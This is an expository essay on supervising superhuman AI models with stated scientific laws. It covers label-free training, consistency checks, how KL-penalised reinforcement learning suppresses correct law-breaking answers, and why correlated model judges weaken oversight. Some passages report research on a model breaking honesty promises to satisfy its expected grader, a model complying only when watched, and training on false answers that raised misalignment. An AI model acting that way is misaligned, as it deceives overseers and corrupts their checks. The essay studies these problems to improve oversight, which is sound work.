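# When a superhuman AI model would be right to break the scientific laws its overseers state

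## Supervising a model with stated laws instead of answers

Machine learning usually depends on examples with known answers. A person labels thousands of photographs, a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers) trains on them until its outputs match the labels, and the person then tests it on new photographs. This method fails when nobody can supply or recognise the right answer. The problem appeared early in chess, where the best programs have long played better than anyone who might judge their moves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably check.

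An overseer who doesn't know the right answers can still supervise a model using general laws. For example, someone who cannot tell how high a thrown cushion is in a video frame may know how thrown things move in general. Someone with no idea who will win an election still knows that a candidate's chances of winning and of not winning add up to one. A domain law is a general statement of this kind that experts accept and an overseer can write down. A constraint is a domain law written as a test, which a model's output can pass, fail, or pass to a measurable degree. An output that fails the test is called a violation, even if it is true.

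Writing down a law takes less knowledge than answering the questions it governs, and a single law covers any number of cases. But domain laws reflect what experts currently believe, and some accepted laws have turned out to be false, or true only within limits that nobody had noticed. A model that knows more than its overseers should sometimes be right where the law is wrong, and the same test that catches its mistakes will then count its correct answer as a mistake.

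### Learning heights from the law of gravity

Stewart and Ermon (2017) showed in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge* that a neural network can learn from a stated law. They filmed 65 throws of an object with a laptop webcam at ten frames a second, which produced 602 images. Their network takes one small image and returns a number that should be the object's height. They gave it no heights to learn from.

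The researchers gave the network an equation instead of correct answers. An object moving under gravity alone has height h₀ + v₀t + ½at² at time t, where a is −9.8 metres per second squared. The starting height h₀ and starting speed v₀ differ from throw to throw, but the curvature of the path is always the same. In each round of training, the program takes runs of five consecutive frames, and the network outputs five numbers for each run. The program finds the parabola with gravity's curvature that best fits those numbers, choosing h₀ and v₀ freely, and adds up the distances between the numbers and the curve. Then it adjusts the network to reduce that total. After 4,000 rounds, the network tracked the object. Training a model on constraints alone, without examples of correct answers, is called label-free supervision.

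This works because the network handles each frame separately and isn't given the frame's time, so it cannot compute a parabola from time alone. Its outputs can follow a parabola only if they depend on something in the picture that also follows one, and in these videos the thrown object was the obvious candidate.

Stewart and Ermon tested the network on images they had kept out of training, where they had measured the heights by hand. The network's outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with these measurements. Random outputs would have scored about 12%. A second network, trained on labelled heights in the ordinary way, reached 94.5%, but its task was somewhat easier because it did not have to allow for the object's distance from the camera. The law could therefore largely replace labels, at least for one object in front of a fixed camera.

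Correlation ignores scale, however. The paper's printed equation omits the ½ in front of the acceleration. If the program used this equation, the network would have learned heights twice as large as the real ones and received exactly the same score. A network trained on a wrong law can therefore test well if the test doesn't detect that particular error.

Obeying a true law can also be necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, so a model can obey it and learn nothing. For video of a man walking across the frame, Stewart and Ermon used the rule that his speed is constant over short periods. A network that returns the same number for every image obeys this rule, because the speed it implies is always zero. Training always ended there until they added a reward for varied outputs and a penalty for leaving a fixed range. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*,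 had the same problem eight years later when they rewarded a video generator for motion with constant acceleration. With that reward alone, objects vanished from the videos, since an absent object can't break the rule. The measured error in acceleration still fell by about 24%, compared with about 8% for the full method, which adds a term that keeps the object's appearance steady.

Suppose the object in Stewart and Ermon's videos is a drone, whose rotors supply a force that the equation leaves out. If the drone hovers, the correct output is five equal heights, and the best-fitting gravity parabola misses these by about 8 centimetres a frame. Training counts this gap as the network's error and pushes its outputs away from the correct heights. The equation is correct for free fall, but the overseer has applied it to something that is not in free fall. This makes it a misspecified law, which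 is a constraint that is false or that someone applies outside the range where it holds. Le and colleagues state the range of their own rule, which covers objects under "time-invariant external forces". That range includes a hovering drone but not one that speeds up and brakes.

An overseer who can see the rotors will stop using the equation. The hard case is when the overseer does not know that rotors exist and a much more capable model's answer is that the object is hovering.

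### Checking answers against one another

An overseer can use the law of gravity to compare a model's outputs with the outside world. An overseer can also compare the outputs with each other, as software engineers have done since 1998, when T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, instead of asking what the correct output is.

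*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this to models whose answers nobody can grade. Under each of its rules, if the questions stand in relation P, the true answers must stand in relation Q. When a model's answers break a rule, at least one is wrong, though the check cannot show which.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates any position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change the game, so its rating should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions and found that rotation or reflection changed the rating by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In the worst cases they print, the estimated chance of winning shifted by up to 69%. A beginner can see that two different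 ratings for equivalent positions can't both be right, even when no grandmaster could give the correct rating.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested forecasting by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, predict quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower. Each of the 50 questions asked for values in five years between 2025 and 2040, and 16% of the resulting series broke the rule badly. A series that breaks the rule must contain at least one wrong prediction, and overseers can know this before they know the outcomes.

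Unlike the falling-object equation, such checks leave room for discovery. A model with a surprising but correct evaluation of a chess position can pass by evaluating the mirrored position the same way. But the checks leave just as much room for consistent error. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

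### The methods in 2025 and 2026

The models tested in both papers are long out of date, but the methods have moved from small demonstrations into the training of large language models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data by searching for labels that it could predict from one another and that obeyed simple logic, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum cannot both be true. They used a scaled-up version to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model of that year. On average, it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The logical rule mainly blocked useless solutions, such as giving every item the same label, while most of the information came from what the model already knew.

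Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, set out to sort political statements by factual correctness without labels, but almost every method they tried sorted them by political leaning instead. They add that such a failure may go unnoticed in real use, because there are no labels to expose it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewarding a model for its own confidence, or for agreement among its answers, improves its performance at first but later makes it collapse, since the reward only amplifies what the model already favoured. Rewards that exploit the gap between finding a solution and checking one did not cause this collapse in preliminary tests. This favours supervising a model with laws that have content of their own over only rewarding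 agreement.

Making a model's answers obey a valid rule can make them less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's stated probabilities were adjusted, without training, until they obeyed the rules of probability. Making the probabilities of statements and their negations consistent raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Making the probabilities of two paraphrases agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%, because the compromise was sometimes further from the truth. Training on the same rules did improve factual accuracy.

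### When a violation could be correct

How seriously an overseer should take a violation depends on the kind of statement the model violates. Four kinds can serve as constraints, and a model would be right to violate each under different conditions.

The rules of logic, which can be taken to include the basic rules of probability, have no true exceptions. If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is false. A model can be right to violate such a rule only if the overseer has misapplied it, which happens often with ordinary language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the question too much or too little, as when a supposedly harmless misspelling turned "capital"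 into "apitpul". An exact rule such as x² = (−x)² can't be misapplied in this way. The rule that a sprint record can only fall over time is less exact. After Ben Johnson admitted to doping in 1989, athletics' governing body struck out the 9.83 seconds he had run two years earlier, and the official record rose to 9.92. A forecaster who foresaw such a ruling would be right to break the rule.

Proved theorems are nearly as safe. One example is the symmetry of a chessboard without pawns, which follows from the rules of chess. An answer that violates a theorem can be correct only if the proof contains an error, the case falls outside the theorem's hypotheses (a board with pawns, for example), or the axioms are inconsistent, which is a remote possibility.

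Empirical laws are different, because experiments have confirmed them only over some range of conditions and to some precision. A model can be right to violate one if the case lies outside that range, or if the law omits something that affects the result, as with the drone. It can also be right if the law fails within the range by an amount too small for earlier instruments to detect. Physicists have abandoned laws for these reasons before. Equations seldom include the range over which they were tested, so it is hard for the overseer to tell whether a case falls outside it.

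Unproved assumptions are the weakest of the four, though experts may rely on them just as much. For example, computer scientists base work on the assumption that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly. A model could be right to violate this assumption without any theorem or measurement being wrong. The evidence against the violation is that many able people have failed to find a counterexample, which is weak evidence about a model that searches better than they do.

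An overseer who puts all four into one list of laws, with one penalty for breaking any of them, throws this information away.

### Two mistakes about violations

An overseer can make a constraint hard, so that no output may break it, or soft, so that breaking it adds a penalty that strong enough evidence can outweigh. (Fluri and colleagues use "hard" differently, for rules that always hold.) Stewart and Ermon's equation is soft in form, since it penalizes a poor fit to the parabola but doesn't forbid one. But training without labels provides no measured heights to outweigh the penalty, and without such evidence a soft constraint restricts the model almost as much as a hard one.

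Whichever form the overseer chooses, they can reject a true violation, discarding a correct answer because the law was false or did not apply. They can also accept a false violation, mistaking an error for a discovery. A hard constraint prevents the overseer from accepting false violations, but guarantees that they will reject true ones whenever the law is wrong. In Cho and colleagues' sample, an overseer who rejected every violation would have been mistaken in about 38% of cases. Checking for violations also misses wrong answers that break no law, which are common too. In about 27% of their tests, the model's original answer was wrong but passed the check.

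Supervising a model with stated laws therefore raises two questions. When a model breaks a law, how can an overseer who could not have found the answer tell whether it is a discovery or an error? And does training on the law cause suppression, the loss of true outputs that the law marks as wrong? Suppression would limit what the overseer can review, because a large enough penalty removes correct but forbidden answers during training, and the overseer can only judge violations that the model still produces.

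## What a penalty for breaking a law does to a correct answer

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and a stated law implies that it is 8. An overseer trains a model on two terms. The data term, (y − 10)², measures how far the model's output y lies from an accurate measurement. The law term, λ(y − 8)², measures how far y lies from the law's value, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that distance counts. Training looks for the y that minimises

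(y − 10)² + λ(y − 8)².

The sum is smallest where its slope, 2(y − 10) + 2λ(y − 8), is zero. Solving for y gives y = (10 + 8λ)/(1 + λ).

The output is a weighted average of the measurement (10) and the law's prediction (8), so every positive λ moves it away from the truth. With λ = 0 the output is 10. With λ = 1 it is 9, which matches neither the measurement nor the law. With λ = 9 it is 8.2, and as λ grows without limit it approaches 8.

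More data can help if the program adds up the squared errors. For n measurements that all read 10, the minimum is then at (10n + 8λ)/(n + λ). With λ = 9, nine measurements raise the output to 9, and 81 raise it to 9.8. Many programs average the errors instead, which removes n from the formula, so a thousand agreeing measurements have the same effect as one.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it squares the distance. Stewart and Ermon used absolute distances for their law term. If both terms in the example used absolute distances, the output would stay at 10 for any λ below 1 and jump to 8 for any λ above 1, with no compromise between the two. With a squared data term and an absolute law term, the output falls from 10 by λ/2 and reaches 8 at λ = 4. A soft constraint can therefore act as a hard one at a finite penalty weight.

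*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (Ma, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict in networks trained on physical equations and adds a learned correction term to address it.

### Training on the law alone

Label-free supervision drops the data term, leaving only the penalty λ(y − 8)², which is smallest at y = 8 whether λ is 0.01 or 1,000. Softening a constraint helps only when other evidence favours a different answer. Stewart and Ermon's reward for varied outputs can move the output away from 8, but it contains no information that would move it towards 10.

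A similar problem arises when developers reward a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, since that reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. He et al. proved that this reward drives the probability of the initial majority answer towards 1 geometrically, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual mathematics problems through such training in three small models. Overall, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and 0.7% were newly learned. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, they examined the problems in a standard test set that it got wrong at the end of training. The correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. An overseer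 who watched only the model's average score on the test set would still have seen it rise from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, lost accuracy on only 0.8% of the same problems, since most of its answers were right to begin with. That low rate offers little reassurance about discoveries, because an answer that contradicts accepted theory will usually start in the minority, even among a good model's answers.

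Researchers have not settled when training on majority votes works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a majority-vote reward share a component across a batch of problems. Wrong votes on unrelated problems may push a model in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Errors from a false law are less likely to cancel, because the law pushes the model towards the same mistake in every case it covers.

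### The calculation for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, since otherwise the model may produce only a few high-scoring answers. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) is its probability afterwards, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

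The distribution that does best on this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of a single answer, while holding the total at 1, gives R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0, with the same c for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

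A true answer that breaks the law might start with a probability of 1%. If it receives a reward of −1, every other answer receives 0, and β is 0.1, its weight becomes 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The other answers keep a combined weight of 0.99, so after rescaling, the true answer's probability is about 5 in 10 million.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence. On that reading, a penalty of 1 at β = 0.1 has the same effect as a test result that is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right. An overseer who chooses β to keep training stable therefore also sets, perhaps without noticing, how much confidence to place in the law. A factor of 22,000 might suit conservation of energy, but it is hard to defend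 for an unproved assumption.

If an answer has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the example.

| β | Probability of the true answer | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 | 1 in 270 | about 810 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 2,800 | about 8,300 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.2 million | about 6.5 million |
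| 0.05 | 1 in 48 billion | about 140 billion |

Researchers use values of β in this range. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with β between 0.05 and 1 in *A Comedy of Estimators*, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests from 0.3 down to 0.001. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew an unusually large number of answers per question, up to 16,384. At β = 0.1, that many samples would include the answer in the example less than 1% of the time. An overseer who has kept a copy of the starting model would be far more likely to find the answer by sampling from that copy.

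Sampling more from the trained model also doesn't improve the ratio of true violations to false ones. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. If the starting model produced 50 false violations for every true one, the trained model does too, although the penalty makes both kinds rarer.

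Other evidence can save the answer here, as the data term did in the first example, but it does so through a second reward. Suppose this reward is given for agreement with an experiment. If the true answer gets 1.2 from it and loses 1 for breaking the law, its weight relative to an answer with no reward rises by a factor of e², about 7. If it gets 0.8, its weight falls by the same factor. A small change in either reward can decide whether the model usually gives the answer or hardly ever does.

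An overseer can also start by choosing what share of answers may break the law. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a formula for the β that produces a chosen pass rate. If 99% of the starting model's answers pass and the overseer wants one answer in a thousand to break the law, β should be about 0.43. As β approaches zero, the ideal result approaches the starting model with every violation removed, which is a hard constraint.

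Real training may not reach the ideal distribution that the formula describes. Shah and colleagues show that a common way of programming the drift penalty does not optimise the intended objective, and Dymetman notes that some recent work omits the penalty. A network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. In a toy example, Dymetman trained a very simple model on 27 possible sequences, of which nine passed the test. At β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on one of those nine, which shows that training can also make answers that obey the law disappear.

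Raising β protects rare answers, but how much it hurts performance varies with the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* compares a strong drift penalty, β = 0.3, with a method that rehearses correct solutions the model has already found. On one task, the penalty kept more variety and slightly more correct answers than rehearsal did. On another, the model trained with the penalty found a correct answer within eight tries for only 21% of problems, compared with 82% with rehearsal.

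### Three forms of suppression

Suppression can mean that the model stops producing the true answer, stops looking for it, or still represents it internally but outputs something that avoids the penalty. The mathematics shows that a penalised answer becomes rarer in the ideal distribution. The other two outcomes depend on how the model arrives at its outputs, so experiments are needed to test for them.

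Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning to find which questions they stopped solving. They counted a question as lost if the original model solved it at least once and the trained model never did in the same number of samples. One trained model lost 175 questions and gained 48, even though training generally made a single attempt more accurate. On puzzles that involve counting legs, an earlier version of that model solved 28% at the first attempt, compared with 4% before training. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 30% and the original model solved 40%. The rewards in these experiments favoured correct answers, so the losses occurred without a penalty for breaking a false law.

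The formula partly predicts what a model stops looking for, because it applies to whole outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Suppose one first step leads to a violation 99% of the time, while all other first steps lead to answers that pass. At β = 0.1, the probability of taking that step falls about a hundredfold, even though no penalty applies to the step itself. The formula doesn't predict whether the model could still finish the argument if it took the step.

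Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A computer can list every solution, and the researchers grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and operation. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all solutions that turned up in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%. The trained model reached solutions with openings it rarely chose in 1.8% of attempts, but in 21.2% when the researchers wrote the opening for it. Earlier in training, it had reached them in only 11.3% of attempts with the same help, so training had made the model better at completing these solutions but less likely to try them.

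Zhou and Li explain the narrowing by the fact that training adjusts the model only on answers it samples, so an opening that starts out rare gets little reinforcement and becomes rarer. An overseer could use their method on a stated law by giving the model a first step that assumes the law fails, then seeing how far the model gets. But their reward never marked a correct solution as wrong, so their result doesn't show whether a model would keep the skill if training penalized the solution itself.

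The formula describes only outputs, so it gives no information about what a model represents internally. Researchers study internal representations with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports two models whose internal activity perfectly separated true from false statements containing a negation. One model made only weak use of this information in its answers, and the other tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. Further training corrected the answers while the probes' results stayed at their maximum, so training can change what a model outputs without changing what it represents.

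The same thing can happen in the harmful direction. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions, but it still assigned more probability to the true answer when offered a choice between a true and a false one. However, the wrong answers it had learned became harder to distinguish from true ones with probes.

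This training also raised the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions, from 4% to over 60% as the mathematics answers became more wrong. In a second experiment, each model learned a single false fact, and misalignment correlated at 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true one. If penalties for breaking a law have the same effect, a model that learns to state a law it represents as false could also become less trustworthy on other subjects. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained directly on false answers and did not test a penalty.

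Reinforcement learning provides closer evidence that a model can learn to output whatever it expects to pass. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader (the program that assigns rewards) rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model like the late version might state the law whenever it expected a check, so its overseer would see only compliance.

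An overseer could in principle recover a correct answer that survives inside the model, but it may not survive. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after a model is trained on documents that treat a false claim as fact, the claim looks more like known truths than known falsehoods on standard probes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on a coherent account of a world where a false fact was true. In most cases the false fact replaced the true one internally. This training damaged the model's knowledge of the fact more than training it simply to assert the falsehood did, though for 11 of 12 facts it left the model less misaligned.

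### When the penalty is worth its cost

Defenders of constraints can reply that most violations are mistakes. For example, a model might give 100 answers, of which 60 obey the law and 40 break it. If 30 of the 60 are right but only one of the 40 is, removing every violation raises accuracy from 31% to 50%. This eliminates 39 errors but also one discovery.

Removing violations improves accuracy whenever they are right less often than the answers that pass. Accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. In this example, removing them does as much harm as good if the discovery's benefit is 39 times the harm of an average error. A wrong dose of medicine may do far more harm than a missed improvement, whereas a wrong conjecture in mathematics may waste only the time it takes to check. The calculation also depends on the proportion of violations that are true, which overseers seldom know.

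Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, measured this trade-off for a real rule. Their filter accepts a chemical formula if its atoms can take charges that add up to zero and are consistent with how strongly each element attracts electrons. At one setting, it rejected 5.4% of a reference set of crystals and between 4.4% and 9.2% of the formulas from each of six AI generators, so it barely distinguished the two.

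A stricter setting allows an element only those charges that make up at least half of its recorded occurrences. For perovskites, a family of crystals with a shared structure, this cut the number of candidate formulas from 11,091 to 781. The share of experimentally reported perovskites that passed also fell, from 90.7% to 34.9%. Reported materials are about five times as common in the shorter list, which helps a laboratory that can test only a few candidates. The list is less useful to a chemist looking for unusual charges, so Mastej and colleagues made the strictness adjustable.

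The rule was used both to screen finished lists of formulas and as a reward in training. If the rule is wrong, a laboratory that screens a finished list can keep the rejected formulas and return to them later, but a model trained with the rule as a reward may no longer propose them.

Even a false law can help a model whose other evidence is poor. If the measurement in the first example had a typical error (standard deviation) of 2, its expected squared error would be 4. The law is always off by 2, so its squared error is also 4. With λ = 1, the output would be the average of the two, and its expected squared error would be only 2. In general, the best λ is the variance of the measurement divided by the square of the law's error.

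Suppose a better model has evidence with a typical error of 0.2. Its expected squared error is 0.04 without the law and 1.01 with λ = 1, about 25 times as large. The best λ falls from 1 for the weaker model to 0.01 for this one. A penalty weight that helps a weaker model can therefore greatly increase a stronger model's error, and the overseer can't calculate the right weight without knowing how wrong the law is.

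## How to tell a discovery from an error when a law is broken

An overseer who sees a model break a law can first use Bayes' rule to estimate how often such violations are correct. Suppose the law fails in 1 of every 10,000 questions, the model reports the failure 90% of the time, and it breaks the law by mistake in 1% of the questions where the law holds. In a million answers, the law fails 100 times and the model reports 90 of these failures. It also breaks the law by mistake 9,999 times. Therefore 90 of the 10,089 violations, or about 0.9%, are discoveries.

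If the mistake rate falls to 0.01%, the model produces about 100 false violations per million answers, and the share of violations that are real discoveries rises to about 47%. Violations therefore deserve more attention as models become more reliable.

Suppose the overseer also has a check that passes 90% of discoveries and 5% of errors. A pass multiplies the odds that a violation is a discovery by 90/5, or 18. With a mistake rate of 1%, discoveries make up 0.9% of all violations, about 14% of those that pass the check, and about 74% of those that also pass a second, independent check with the same pass rates.

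| Mistaken violations, as a share of answers | Violations per million answers | Discoveries among them | After one check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,100 | 0.9% | 14% | 74% |
| 0.1% | about 1,090 | 8% | 62% | 97% |
| 0.01% | about 190 | 47% | 94% | 99.7% |

The share rises down the table because the model makes fewer mistakes. A penalty that reduced all violations by the same proportion would leave the share at 0.9%.

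An overseer can estimate the mistake rate from questions where experiments have already confirmed the law, though the rate on harder questions is probably higher. There is no similar way to measure how often the law fails. For a well-tested empirical law, 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. If the true rate is 1 in a million, only about 3% of the law-breaking answers that pass two independent checks would be discoveries, for the model with a 1% mistake rate.

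### Why a second model may not be an independent check

The easiest check to arrange is asking another model. But the overseer may multiply the odds by 18 for each of two checks only if errors that pass the first are no more likely than other errors to pass the second. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are independent in this sense.

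Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what the models' accuracies would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. Their score is (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and rises as the models share more mistakes. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to those of nine other models that served as judges. The judges then marked the open-ended answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

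Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and after adjustment for the models' real accuracy it remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice form.

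Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but they did not establish why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and also finds that models from the same developer make more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

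Adding more judges helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated that their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

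Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what correlation does to the two checks. If the checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 5%, this probability is 0.25% when ρ is 0. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models, which raises the probability to 1.4%, almost six times as high. Two checks then raise the share of discoveries from 0.9% to about 34%, compared with 74% when ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, the second check adds nothing, and the share stays at the 14% reached after the first.

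Choosing a checker from a different model family reduced the correlation in the tests but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. This rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The checkers' accuracy varied much more from pair to pair and mattered more.

The second model has probably learned the stated law from the same textbooks as the overseer, so it may reject discoveries that violate the law for the same reason the overseer would. If it passes 5% of errors and only 5% of discoveries, its approval doesn't change the odds that a result is a discovery rather than an error.

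### A conflict does not locate the error

Even a reliable observation that conflicts with a law does not show that the law is false. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Pierre Duhem (1914) argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including theories of how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not determine which. For example, Newton's particle theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that physicists could have kept the idea that light is made of particles and changed the assumptions about how water acts on them.

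Duhem's discussion of falling bodies applies to the constraint that Stewart and Ermon used. If a precise instrument shows that a falling body's acceleration varies slightly, a physicist can reject the law of free fall or decide that the body was not falling freely, because air resisted it. Similarly, if a network outputs five equal heights where the constraint requires a parabola, the network or the law may be wrong. Other possible explanations are that the object is a drone, the camera's recorded frame rate is incorrect, or a programmer left the ½ out of the formula.

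W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. Quine argued that people can keep any statement if they change enough others, and that "no statement is immune to revision", including the laws of logic. Philosophers call the general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. An overseer still has to hold logic fixed in practice, because a model that was free to revise it could explain away any contradiction.

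*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) proposes a solution that uses probabilities. Its example is a nineteenth-century conflict between the moon's observed motion and a prediction from Newton's theory. The prediction also relied on the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were negligible. Dorling gives the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. He supposes that only 2% of the probability of rival theories belongs to ones that explain the observation while keeping the assumption. The observation then divides the theory's odds by 1 + 0.02 × 1.5, where 1.5 is the odds of the assumption. The theory's probability drops only to 0.897, while the assumption's drops to 0.003.

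The starting probabilities affect the outcome less than one might expect. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the observation lowers them to 0.56 and 0.067, so the assumption ends up far less probable than the theory even though it started out more probable. The theory's probability barely falls because its rivals explain the observation no better. By this reasoning, an observation that conflicts with a law does little to lower the law's probability until someone has a rival theory that explains the observation.

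Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that by the same arithmetic scientists would blame the theory if the numbers assigned to the theory and the assumption were swapped. The calculation reconstructs a judgement that scientists have already made and gives no independent reason to accept it. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, agrees that the standard solution begs the question, but offers another Bayesian one. Mayo would have scientists test the other assumptions separately, and blame the theory only after those assumptions have passed tests they would probably have failed if false.

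Mayo's advice is more useful to an overseer, because the overseer has no agreed starting probabilities for a superhuman model's claims. The overseer can measure the frame rate, inspect the program and look for rotors without first deciding how much to trust the model. But these tests cover only the assumptions that somebody has thought to list.

### The marks of a discovery

Scientists and philosophers have proposed several signs that an answer that breaks a law is a discovery. Each sign is useful to the extent that discoveries have it more often than errors do.

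A checkable proof is the best way to tell a discovery from an error. A simple program can verify every step of a complete proof, so the overseer need not trust the model or understand how it found the argument. An error can still pass if the formal statement differs from the claim the overseer had in mind. The greater limitation is that a proof shows only what follows from its premises, so it can settle whether a mathematical conjecture is false but not whether real objects satisfy the premises of a physical theory.

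For empirical laws, a successful new prediction is usually the strongest evidence. It counts for more when the result would be unlikely if the model were wrong. Dorling estimates that a prediction of the right sign and within 10% of the right size has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding by luck. If discoveries always pass such a test, one success raises the share in the opening example from 0.9% to about 15%, and two independent successes raise it to about 78%. The overseer must record the predictions before seeing the results, since a model that offers 100 of them will get about five right by luck. Success also does not prove a theory true outside the range of the test. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes, but the same method led them to predict a planet near Mercury that does not exist.

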